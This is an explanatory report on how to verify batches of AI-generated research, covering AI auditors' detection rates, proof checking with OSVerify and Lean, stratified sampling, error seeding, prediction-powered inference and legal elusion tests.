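| Scientific code, auditor given the whole problem | 8 | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
| Scientific code, auditor given one step | 8 | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Results fabricated consistently | 4 | 92% of 25 | 16% of 74 |
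| Data tables | 4 | 46.4% of 140 | 2.9% of 140 |

A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty short programs. Eight independent readings at that rate would together have flagged about 60%. The eight actual readings flagged about 30%, because they tended to miss the same programs.

If 10% of a batch of programs were faulty, a program that passed all eight readings would still have an 8.5% chance of being faulty. Adding the other two models would lower that chance only to 8.3%, and more than a third of the sound programs would be wrongly flagged. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, did somewhat better with four readings, flagging 32.7% of the faulty programs and 10.7% of the sound ones.

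The 30% may understate what an auditor can do. Every faulty program in the test had already passed one set of tests, which removes the easy faults. In some cases the auditor also could not have known what the hidden tests expected. Two AI raters judged that the written instructions left the expected answer open for 44 of the 57 faulty programs that none of the first three auditor models flagged. One of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study, so people need to check this explanation.

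Small changes to the procedure had large effects. When minor objections counted as well as serious ones, the share of faulty programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged rose from about 4% to 59%, and the share of sound programs it flagged rose from 3% to 34%. One added sentence telling GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of programs it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. With the scientific code, the auditor had objected to many correct programs because they solved only one step of a larger problem. It made this objection less often once the instructions named the step. A signer therefore can't apply a detection rate from one auditing set-up to another, even if the model is the same.

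### Numbers that agree and are wrong

Dong's second test compared the AI auditor with a mechanical check called number tracing. Every number in a report is linked to the line of the file it came from, and a program checks that the two match. Dong started with 74 correct scientific programs and made a faulty version of each program's results. In 49 of these, the report, the results file and the log of the run were inconsistent with each other. In the other 25, Dong made the same change to a value in all three places, either changing it by 5% or multiplying it by a thousand.

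Number tracing caught all 49 contradictions with no false alarms, but it caught none of the 25 consistent fabrications. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its flags rested on wrong calculations, which leaves 21 sound ones.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports. Dong read these flags and found that eight described real defects, which Dong had accidentally introduced while building the test. The other four were false alarms. A false-alarm rate measured this way will partly reflect the tester's own errors unless the tester first confirms that the clean items are clean.

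Rerunning the program is a stronger mechanical check than tracing, because it produces a new number to compare with the report. It missed four faults, all in values so close to zero that the change fell within the comparison's tolerance. But rerunning can only confirm what the program computes, so if the program contains the wrong formula, the second run gives the same wrong answer.

In the third test, on tables of physical data, a program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of 140 planted faults, and the AI auditor caught 65. Together they caught 112, because each caught some that the other missed. The AI auditor noticed, for instance, that a mean atomic radius whose units had been changed was impossibly small for those atoms. It missed all 20 tables with one shuffled column and all 20 with duplicated rows, which a simple program can find in a table of any length.

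These results favour using both kinds of check, but they come from tests on small files with planted faults. Dong registered the plans for these tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. However, AI models reviewed the reports and made all the ratings. The auditor mostly worked the answers out by hand, so its success with fabrications may not extend to research whose calculations take a week of computing.

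### An error that twelve rounds of AI checks missed

Changing the checking procedure can help even when the model stays the same. In OSVerify, a system for checking proofs, one AI agent goes through the proof piece by piece and proposes possible errors, and another judges each proposal separately. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) explains that a checker looking for an error has to search the whole proof, while a checker given a specific objection only has to decide whether it is right and whether it breaks the proof.

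*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports tests of checking methods on attempted proofs of the First Proof problems, 59 wrong and 35 right. OSVerify's developers deliberately used a weak model and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the right proofs. A majority vote of 16 reviews rejected 35.9% of the wrong proofs. OSVerify rejected 58.0% with the same model, and 62.3% after the developers trained its second agent. At a detection rate of 58%, a clean sample of 59 proofs would give a zero-error bound of about 8.5%, compared with 13.8% for the vote. The false-alarm limit is uncertain because 5% of 35 proofs allows only one wrong rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 13%.

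Liu also describes several uses of OSVerify on new research, including checking a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft, and it suggested repairs. It was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. The rounds probably either had a much lower chance than 50% of catching it or tended to miss the same errors, or both.

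In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof in representation theory, and OSVerify found a major error that an AI review had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, which then passed three more AI reviews, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI's October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, according to Liu, and the main conclusions held after revision.

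Liu helped develop OSVerify and is an author of the Manin paper, so these reports come from people with an interest in the system's success. These selected cases show that OSVerify can find errors that other AI checks miss, but they don't give its detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors it missed in the same papers. The eleven preprints all concerned prominent problems, so they aren't a random sample of the 722 manuscripts. But they do suggest that more manuscripts had errors than the 17 withdrawn or revised in the first days.

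### What a Lean proof guarantees

Readers of a proof in Lean don't need to trust the author or the reviewer about individual steps. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules. An AI system can use even an unreliable method to find the proof, because the kernel will reject it if a step fails. The kernel could contain a bug, but its small size makes it easier for people to examine, and every Lean proof depends on the same kernel.

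A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, the definitions used and any assumptions the author added. The signer still has to check the statement, definitions and assumptions.

Added assumptions are the easiest to find. An author can declare an unproved statement as an axiom, and Lean's kernel will accept proofs that rely on it. But Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and LeanEval, a public site that tests AI systems on formal proofs, rejects any submission that adds one.

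An assumption inside the theorem is harder to notice. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist and the claim is therefore true of all of them. The problem is obvious in that example, but a research theorem may have ten conditions, and it can take an expert to see that no object satisfies them all.

Changing a definition can change a theorem's meaning without altering its wording. For example, mathematicians use "solution" of a differential equation in several senses, and a theorem that is hard to prove in one sense may be easy or false in another. An expert can usually tell from context which sense an author means, but the formal version has to use a specific one. If it uses the wrong one, the result is a misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one.

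### Mistakes in statements that people had reviewed

Even careful specialists misformalise theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals*, a leading pure mathematics journal, in Lean by hand. The team had experience with Lean and checked every statement in depth for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to audit the statements.

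| Result of the AI audits | Statements |
|---|---|
| No significant issue | 32 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the team's formal statement | 11 |

So 11 of the 50 statements (22%) were faulty even though people had approved them. The team checked the AI systems' findings themselves and corrected the statements before release. The rate might be higher for harder material, because the team began with the theorems that were easiest to state. Even if they had chosen the theorems at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from 13% to 35%.

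The seven faults in the published papers were mostly trivial. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of a logarithm, but the paper did not exclude the case where the logarithm is zero. A human reader would understand that the authors did not mean to include that case. Lean would not accept a proof of the theorem as printed, because the theorem is false when the logarithm is zero.

The audits are good evidence that AI reviewers can find errors that people miss, but they don't show how many errors remain, because a fault that both models overlooked would not appear in the table. By 2 October 2026 outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs don't show that the statements were formalised correctly, because a statement that was accidentally too weak could also be proved, perhaps more easily. However, nobody had reported another misformalisation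 since the release.

FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, has a similar problem. It has had 511 corrections for misformalisation, about one for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The million-dollar prize is for the version without such a force. A large group of AI agents produced the proof, which came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines.

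According to Liu, mathematicians disputed who deserved credit for the result and whether the formal statement faithfully matched the informal one. On the second question, Liu cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose title states that Lean verification "does not guarantee correct natural language proofs". The objection applies to the argument as well as the statement, because a release like OpenAI's contains an article for people to read and a separate proof for Lean to check. Even if both end in the same theorem, the article may contain an invalid step that the Lean proof avoids. If the statements match, a signer can rely on the Lean proof to vouch for the theorem, but has to check the article's argument before vouching for the article.

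Lean also doesn't show where an idea came from. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all had Lean certificates, but researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

The choice of definitions needs particular care in a theorem about fluids, because Browning and colleagues found that published papers often rely on unstated conventions, including for the meaning of "solution". Their collection includes only two of the 29 papers on partial differential equations that the *Annals* published in the same period.

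### Reading statements instead of proofs

Despite these gaps, Lean reduces the amount that people have to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. He released it as a Lean file of about 17 million lines, according to Liu, with a short explanatory note. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. If the kernel accepts the file, a checker can concentrate on the one-sentence statement of the hypothesis, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

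The saving also applies to a batch. Suppose a checker needs a working day for each proof, but only two hours for a formal statement and its new definitions. One person could then check the statements of the 300 or so results that OpenAI had formalised in October in about 15 weeks, compared with 60 weeks for the proofs. The signer would have no sampling risk, because every statement would have been checked.

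The detection rate would still matter. If the checker left mistakes at the same rate as the *Annals* team did before the AI audits, about 66 of the 300 statements would be wrong. Some of those mistakes would be harmless edge cases, but others could make the theorem much weaker than the paper claims. AI audits would reduce the number, and here the text to examine is short and well defined.

People would find it hard to check the formal proof itself instead. In ordinary mathematics, an intermediate claim shortens the argument or helps a reader follow it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library of Lean proofs and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib, the main human-written Lean library.

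Lean also cannot yet be used for much of current mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated 207 *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to state the main theorem in Lean, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). They formalised 36 of the 40 papers at level 1, but only three of the 56 at level 3 and none of the 74 above level 3. Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions these papers use, and people would have to check each new one.

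A proof can also depend on something outside Lean. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked the proof, and they had not released its numerical part. A signer who checked only the Lean files could not vouch for the whole proof.

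### Where no mechanical check exists

Most research makes claims about the world as well as about numbers or symbols. The available programs cover parts of such a paper.

| Part of a paper | What a program can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical derivation | Each step follows from the assumptions | The assumptions describe the real situation |
| Reported number | It matches the log, and a second run reproduces it | The code calculates the right quantity |
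| Dataset | Units, ranges and duplicates | How people collected the data |
| Reference | The cited work exists | The work supports the claim |

Suppose an AI system writes a paper on an epidemic. Lean could confirm that the paper's equations predict a peak in March, and rerunning the code could reproduce every graph. Neither check would catch the error if the equations assume that people meet at random but most infections actually happen within households. Dong cites a 2026 study of a similar failure in physics, where simulation code ran without error but solved the wrong equations.

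Programs are just as limited with data. A program can flag a blood pressure reading of −80, but it can't detect that a clinic recruited only patients who were well enough to travel. All the readings from that clinic could be accurate, and the average would still be wrong for patients in general. Catching this error requires knowing how the clinic found its patients, which an AI reviewer can't learn from the files unless someone wrote it down.

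AI systems have also made many mistakes in these areas. In the Kosmos reports, for example, scientists refuted interpretations of results far more often than statements about data analysis. Rerunning the code could have caught some of the mistakes in the analysis, but no program could have determined whether an interpretation was reasonable. An expert can judge that, and new observations can test the interpretation. The predictions in the epidemic paper, for instance, could be compared with the next outbreak.

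## How could a sampling scheme be designed for AI-generated research?

Experts still have to judge whatever programs and AI reviewers can't settle. A signer who can't have experts read a whole batch needs a sampling scheme that accounts for the weaknesses of an ordinary spot check. Auditors, survey statisticians and lawyers have already worked out most of the parts of such a scheme.

### Fixing the batch and drawing from it

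A measured error rate applies only to the papers that were on the list when the signer drew the sample. The list can change quickly, as it did after OpenAI's October release, and a developer could quietly drop weak papers after learning which ones the checkers want to see.

The signer should start by publishing a complete list of everything in the batch, with the model version, the instructions and how the developer selected the results. For each file, a program can add a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This takes little work if the developer kept good records. The larger expense is the new sample the signer has to pay for when the developer switches to a new model.

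The papers to be checked should be drawn after the full list of papers is fixed, and nobody should be able to predict the draw. A developer who knows which papers the checkers will read can take extra care over them, and those papers will no longer represent the rest. The signer could announce that it will base the selection on a named public lottery on a future date, and publish the program that turns the winning numbers into a list of papers so that anyone can repeat the draw. This adds almost no work, but the checkers have to read every paper drawn, including ones they would rather skip.

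### Choosing what to read

A random sample can contain no errors but include few of the claims most likely to be wrong. About a fifth of the Kosmos statements that scientists checked were synthesis statements, which failed most often. A random sample of 59 statements with the same mix would include about 11 synthesis statements. If all 59 were sound, the signer could claim that under 5% of the whole batch was faulty, but only that under about 24% of the synthesis statements were.

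Survey statisticians solve this problem by stratification, which means dividing the batch into groups and sampling each one separately. The overall error rate is then

p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …

where each W is a group's share of the batch and each p is the error rate in that group. To claim "under 5%" for each of three kinds of claim, the signer needs 59 clean items of each kind, or 177 in all. The checkers should also spread these over many papers, because related claims carry less information than independent ones.

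Because errors can spread from one result to others, the scheme should include a list of the lemmas, datasets and scripts that several papers share, and of the papers that rely on each. Checkers then examine all of the shared material, starting with whatever supports the most papers. In the imagined batch of 1,000 papers built on 20 foundational results, where every error began in one of those results, checkers would need to read only 20 papers. Real papers also contain errors that don't come from shared material, so the signer still has to sample the rest.

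Making the map can take a lot of work. A program can list the files that a script loads or the lemmas that a Lean proof uses, but in an ordinary paper someone has to notice when an argument uses a construction from elsewhere. OpenAI's revisions in October included clearer dependencies, so the original manuscripts evidently did not always state them clearly.

The signer should also select some papers for checking based on the harm they could do. Suppose 40 papers in a batch of 1,000 could affect medical treatment. If checkers read all 40 and sample the other 960, they spend 40 extra days reading but are certain to examine any paper that sets a drug dose. However, someone has to predict how people will use each result, and might overlook a statistical method that later ends up in a dosing formula.

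### Testing the checkers

Checkers need the code and logs for each sampled paper, since some faults cannot be detected from the text alone. Developers have to save this material, and checkers need more time to review it.

The signer also has to know how many faults the checkers miss, which error seeding can estimate. Someone who won't be checking takes other papers by the same model and plants one error in each, so that the checker gets a single chance to notice a problem. These papers are then mixed with the random sample. The checkers know that some papers contain planted errors but not which ones. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may help the checkers stay alert.

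The planted errors should resemble the model's own as closely as possible. One source is the original versions of corrected papers. For example, the manuscripts that OpenAI later withdrew or revised contain errors that its model made. These errors are still an imperfect test, because they include only those that somebody found, and a checker may have read about them.

Seeding papers with errors takes a lot of work because an expert has to make each error believable and a checker has to read an extra paper. A few seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the checker's detection rate. If a checker catches seven out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 39%, at 95% confidence. If the checker catches 28 out of 40, the lower limit is 56%. The signer also has to keep the altered papers from circulating as real ones.

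Finally, the signer needs to decide in advance what to do about any errors the checkers find. Otherwise the signer may be tempted to repair a faulty paper and draw a new sample. Suppose 5% of the papers in a large batch are faulty and the signer allows up to three samples of 59, stopping at the first clean one. The chance of getting a clean sample is then about 14%, nearly three times the 5% risk the signer claims.

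A written plan might look like this:

| What the checkers find | What the signer does |
|---|---|
| A trivial slip, such as a wrong page number | Records it but does not count it as a fault |
| A serious fault in one paper | Counts it and searches the whole batch for the same mistake |
| A fault in a shared lemma, dataset or script | Withholds approval from every paper that relies on it until someone rechecks them |
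| More faults than the plan allows | Refuses to sign, or has the entire batch checked |

The signer gives up some freedom by following such a plan, and will sometimes have to reject a batch that was good enough.

### Letting an AI check read everything

In a two-phase design, a cheap AI check covers the whole batch, and experts then read a random subset. The experts' readings let the signer measure the AI check's mistakes and correct for them.

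Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let f be 1 if the AI check flags a paper and 0 if it passes it, and let Y be 1 if experts find the paper faulty and 0 if they don't. The AI check alone reads N papers, and both it and the experts read another n. The estimated error rate is

(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The first sum is the share of papers flagged among the N that only the AI checked. The second is the amount by which the AI check overstates the error rate, measured on the n papers that experts also read. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

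Suppose a batch contains 10,300 papers and experts read 300 of them at random, with these results:

| | Experts find it faulty | Experts find it sound |
|---|---|---|
| AI check flags it | 27 | 9 |
| AI check passes it | 6 | 258 |

The AI check flags 36 of these 300 papers and the experts find 33 faulty, so the check overstates the error rate by 3/300, or 1 percentage point. It also flags 1,000 of the other 10,000 papers, or 10%. The estimated error rate is therefore 10% − 1%, or 9%.

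With the AI check, the estimate is 9%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.6 points. The experts' verdicts alone would give 11%, plus or minus 3.5 points. The estimates differ because the random sample happened to include a larger share of flagged papers (12%) than the rest of the batch (10%). Without the AI check, experts would have to read about 560 papers instead of 300 to get the narrower interval.

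The calculation works only if the papers the experts checked are a random sample and the AI check was not trained on the experts' verdicts on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the AI check was trained on those verdicts, it will look more accurate than it is and the interval will be too narrow. The interval also relies on an approximation that works poorly when the sample contains only a few errors.

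The AI check in this example is better than most that researchers have tested on research papers. *PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adjusting the weight given to the AI verdicts, so that a poor check does no harm, though it still helps little. With the best weighting and a very large batch, the share of expert reading that the check saves is the square of the correlation between the AI and expert verdicts. If 10% of a batch is faulty, a check as accurate as the AI auditor that flagged 30% of Dong's faulty programs and 16% of the sound ones would save about 1% of the reading. One as accurate as the checker that Luo and colleagues gave logs and code would save about 9%.

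Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no method of this kind can cut the expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones. This limit can easily apply when errors are rare. For example, if 3% of the papers in a batch are faulty, an AI check that gives the wrong verdict on 3% or more of them all can't cut the experts' work by more than half.

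A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't show that an AI check works. If 5% of a batch is faulty, a check that passes every paper will agree with the experts 95% of the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that people who treat AI predictions as expert labels will plan samples that are too small. An AI check may also be more accurate on some kinds of paper than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a related method that uses the judge's rates of correct and false alarms and can allow these rates to differ between groups.

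None of these methods can correct for errors the experts miss, so the signer still has to divide the estimate by the experts' detection rate.

### Keeping flagged papers separate

An AI check that saves little work in estimating the error rate may still be a good way to find faulty papers. Suppose 30 papers in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, and the check flags 100 papers, including 20 of the faulty ones. Experts who read the flagged papers will find a fault in one of every five, compared with about one in 33 if they read papers at random.

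But the signer would overstate the fault rate by pooling these papers with a random sample. Suppose the experts read all 100 flagged papers in a batch of 1,000 and find 20 faulty, then read 100 drawn at random from the other 900 and find one faulty. Pooling the two groups gives 21 faulty papers in 200, or 10.5%. The experts read every flagged paper but only one in nine of the others, so each faulty paper in the second group represents nine. The correct estimate is 20 + 9 × 1 = 29 faulty papers in the batch, or 2.9%, less than a third of the pooled figure.

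Pooling can also make the error rate look too low. If a signer adds famous results that the developer had already checked with special care, those results' low error rate will hide a higher one in the rest of the batch.

### How lawyers check what software discards

Lawyers already vouch for large document collections that nobody has read in full. In American civil cases, each side must hand over documents that the other side has properly requested, and a lawyer signs the response to certify that it is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. A large case can involve millions of documents, so lawyers use software to discard those that are probably irrelevant. They can then run an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

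In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug-pricing dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered such a test. The drug company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The judge wanted the search to be reasonable rather than perfect. The court required a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes a sample of about 2,400 documents. It also decided in advance that if the sample contained relevant documents, the company would have to hand them over and the two sides would then discuss whether to change the search terms.

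Sampling only the discarded documents can give a badly misleading result. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example with five million documents:

| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Software discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Random sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
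| Estimated relevant documents in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who sampled only the last group would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes and would conclude that the search had found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

A study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a review of 45,004 documents. The standard test of the discarded documents suggested that the search had found 100% of the relevant ones, but a random sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the discard test could not detect relevant documents that human reviewers had wrongly marked irrelevant. For the same reason, a signer who sampled only the papers that passed an AI check would never see a faulty paper that the check flagged but a person wrongly cleared.

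A better design comes from Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). It fixes the collection, divides it into the same three groups and draws 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from them. The lawyers mix these together, and an expert reads them without knowing which group each came from. They then weight the results by group size. The parties also consider the importance of the documents that the review missed. If too many important ones remain, the review continues and they repeat the test. ACEDS reports that courts in two later cases, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, required the same approach.

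Several conditions make this workable. The collection doesn't change during the test, and a lawyer can often decide in minutes whether a document is relevant, so a sample of thousands is affordable. The standard is modest, since under Gilbert's order, finding 70% to 80% of the relevant documents is consistent with an adequate review. The other side also has a reason to challenge poor work, and a court can order further work. In a 2023 case on FindLaw, a company had to redo part of its search and then test a sample of what the new search had left out.

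A signer can define a fixed batch of research papers in the same way, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Reading 3,000 papers at one per working day would take one person about twelve years. A single faulty paper may do more harm than a missing email, and nobody will challenge the work as an opposing lawyer would unless the signer appoints someone to do it.

The legal version also has weaknesses. Its sample must be much larger when relevant documents are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a common design that needs about 385 relevant documents in the sample, which means reading about 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that even a sample of 2,400 gives only a rough estimate of the share of relevant documents found, which might expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

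Experts also miss relevant documents. The expert in the Redgrave study changed his mind about ten documents after reading an AI system's reasoning, which suggests he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant ones. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. Cameron also limits the lesson to yes-or-no questions, because summaries and narratives have no answer key. Legal precedent is stronger for sampling than for AI judgment. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no authority declaring it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant.

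### One scheme worked through

Suppose a signer has a fixed batch of 1,000 results. Specialists read a random sample of 150 and find three that are faulty, and a second reader confirms all three. The specialists also read 40 papers from outside the batch, mixed in with the sample, each with one planted error. They catch 28 of the 40 errors.

The observed error rate is 3/150, or 2%, and the measured detection rate is 28/40, or 70%. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.9%, or about 29 faulty results in the batch.

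Luck could have affected both figures, so a cautious signer works out a limit for each. The highest plausible rate of detectable faults is the p at which the specialists would find three or fewer in 150 only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ + 150p(1 − p)¹⁴⁹ + 11,175p²(1 − p)¹⁴⁸ + 551,300p³(1 − p)¹⁴⁷ = 0.05

The four terms are the chances of finding zero, one, two and three faults. The solution is 5.1%. By the same reasoning, the lowest plausible detection rate is 56%, the rate at which the specialists would catch 28 or more of the 40 planted errors only 5% of the time. Dividing 5.1% by 0.56 gives an upper bound of about 9.1%, or 91 faulty results.

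Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the signer can be at least 90% confident that both are right. For 95% confidence, the signer can allow each limit a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the final bound to about 11%. At one paper a day, the 190 papers would take one person 38 weeks.

All of this assumes that the specialists catch natural errors as often as planted ones. If the planted errors were easier, the true rate could be much higher:

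| True detection rate for natural errors | Estimated error rate | Upper limit from the 150 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 17% |
| 10% | 20% | 51% |

The first limit is below 9.1% because the table treats each detection rate as known. If the specialists caught only 30% of natural errors, the signer's bound of 9.1% would be far too low, and no one could tell from the scheme's own figures.

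One partial safeguard is to have specialists with different training reread the 147 papers that the first group passed. Those papers should contain one or two missed errors if the first group catches 70% of natural errors, and about seven if it catches only 30%. If the second group found five or six, that would show that the planted errors had been too easy to catch. If it found none, the first group might have missed very little, or both groups might miss the same kinds of errors. The second reading would take another 147 days.

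### What the signer could say

The table breaks two possible statements about this scheme into parts. The signer could defend the statement on the left but not the one on the right.

| Defensible | Not defensible |
|---|---|
| "We fixed a list of 1,000 results from one version of the model and drew 150 at random. Specialists read each in full, with its code and logs." | "Independent experts have verified our AI system's research." |
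| "In three of the 150, a main claim was wrong or unsupported. The specialists also caught 28 of 40 errors that we planted in similar papers." | "They found that 98% of the results were correct." |
| "We estimate that about 3% of the batch is faulty. With at least 90% confidence, the rate is no more than about 9%, if the specialists catch natural errors as often as planted ones." | "We have corrected every error they found." |
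| "Nobody has checked the other 850 results for us, and we do not vouch for any one of them." | "Readers can rely on every paper in the collection." |
| "We make no claim about later revisions or new work by the model." | "The system is ready for new problems." |

The right-hand column's sentence about corrections could be true and still mislead people, because repairing three results would leave about 26 faulty ones in the batch, by the signer's own estimate. The 98% figure doesn't account for errors the specialists missed, and the claim about new problems is about the whole process but rests on a sample from one batch.

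The defensible statement is long, and people will shorten it when they repeat it. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the estimated fault rate for the batch: "About 3% of these 1,000 results are probably faulty, and possibly as many as 9%."

### The "Trust, but verify" proposal

A scheme like this one estimates how many results are faulty but leaves specialists to check each result. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose a procedure for these checks. They worry about misformalisation, where a claim is translated unfaithfully into formal language, and about similar mismatches when other tools check a claim. In one Lean formalisation, for example, an estimate involved *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. They cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful,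 so a person has to settle some cases.

The procedure starts with a fixed list of claims, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one later. Several tools, such as Lean and a computer algebra program, check each claim. An AI system writes a separate version of the claim for each tool and translates each version back into plain language. An auditor, which may also be an AI system, compares the translations with the original claim and records any mismatch. A critical mismatch stops the audit until a person decides what to do. People set the claims, review how the system interpreted them, and accept or reject the final verdicts. A separate report records which decisions people made and which the AI made.

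Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two short claims. One was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. Because 0.37 could be exact or rounded, the system tested both readings. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so Lean and the Wolfram Language rejected the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB could not settle either. Only the person who made the claim could say which reading was intended.

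They state that this example is not an evaluation. They did not run the audit or the report on it, and they have not measured how many mismatches the procedure finds or how much time it saves. The same AI system writes the versions for all the tools, so it could misread a claim in the same way each time. They also exclude empirical claims that need testing against new data.

The procedure could still be useful as the first phase of a sampling scheme. It separates claims that look clean from those that need a person's attention because the tools disagree or the wording is ambiguous. Eigner and colleagues caution that a claim every tool misread in the same way would also look clean. A signer would therefore have to draw a random sample from the clean group to estimate how many faults remain there, much as lawyers do with discarded documents. For future work, Eigner and colleagues recommend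 tests with known answers, which would serve the same purpose as error seeding, and having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample.

### Is full checking or a plain warning more honest?

A critic could object that a sampling scheme makes unread papers look vetted. On this view, a signer should either check everything or publish the papers with a warning that nobody has verified them.

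Full checking removes more errors than sampling. If 29 of the 1,000 results in the example are faulty and the specialists catch 70% of faults, reading everything would find about 20 and leave nine, whereas the sample found three and left about 26. But full checking would take one person about four years instead of 38 weeks, and the signer still could not claim the batch was free of errors. Full checking would also need its own planted errors, because without them nobody would know whether nine faults remained or 60.

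A plain warning is accurate and takes no effort to add, but it applies equally to very different batches. Publishers could put the same warning on this batch, with about 3% faulty, and on Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems, 68.5% of which were fundamentally flawed. Reading ten at random from each would almost always be enough to tell them apart. Without such a sample, each reader has to work out separately how much care a batch needs.

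The batch estimate is more useful to someone who deals with the whole collection, such as a librarian deciding whether to index it or a company choosing which of two systems to buy results from. It is of limited use to someone who needs one particular theorem. That person should have the theorem checked, which may take only a day.

The critic is right that readers may take an estimate for the batch as approval of each paper in it. Besides publishing the estimate, the signer can reduce that risk by putting a warning on each of the 850 unread papers: "Nobody has checked this paper. In a random sample from the same batch, checkers found about 2% of papers faulty and probably missed some faults."

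The critic's alternatives are sometimes better. For a batch of about 100 papers, sampling saves so little reading that it may make sense to check them all. It also makes sense to check any paper that could cause serious harm the first time someone uses it. If the signer has no measured detection rate and no way to get one, the plain warning is more honest.
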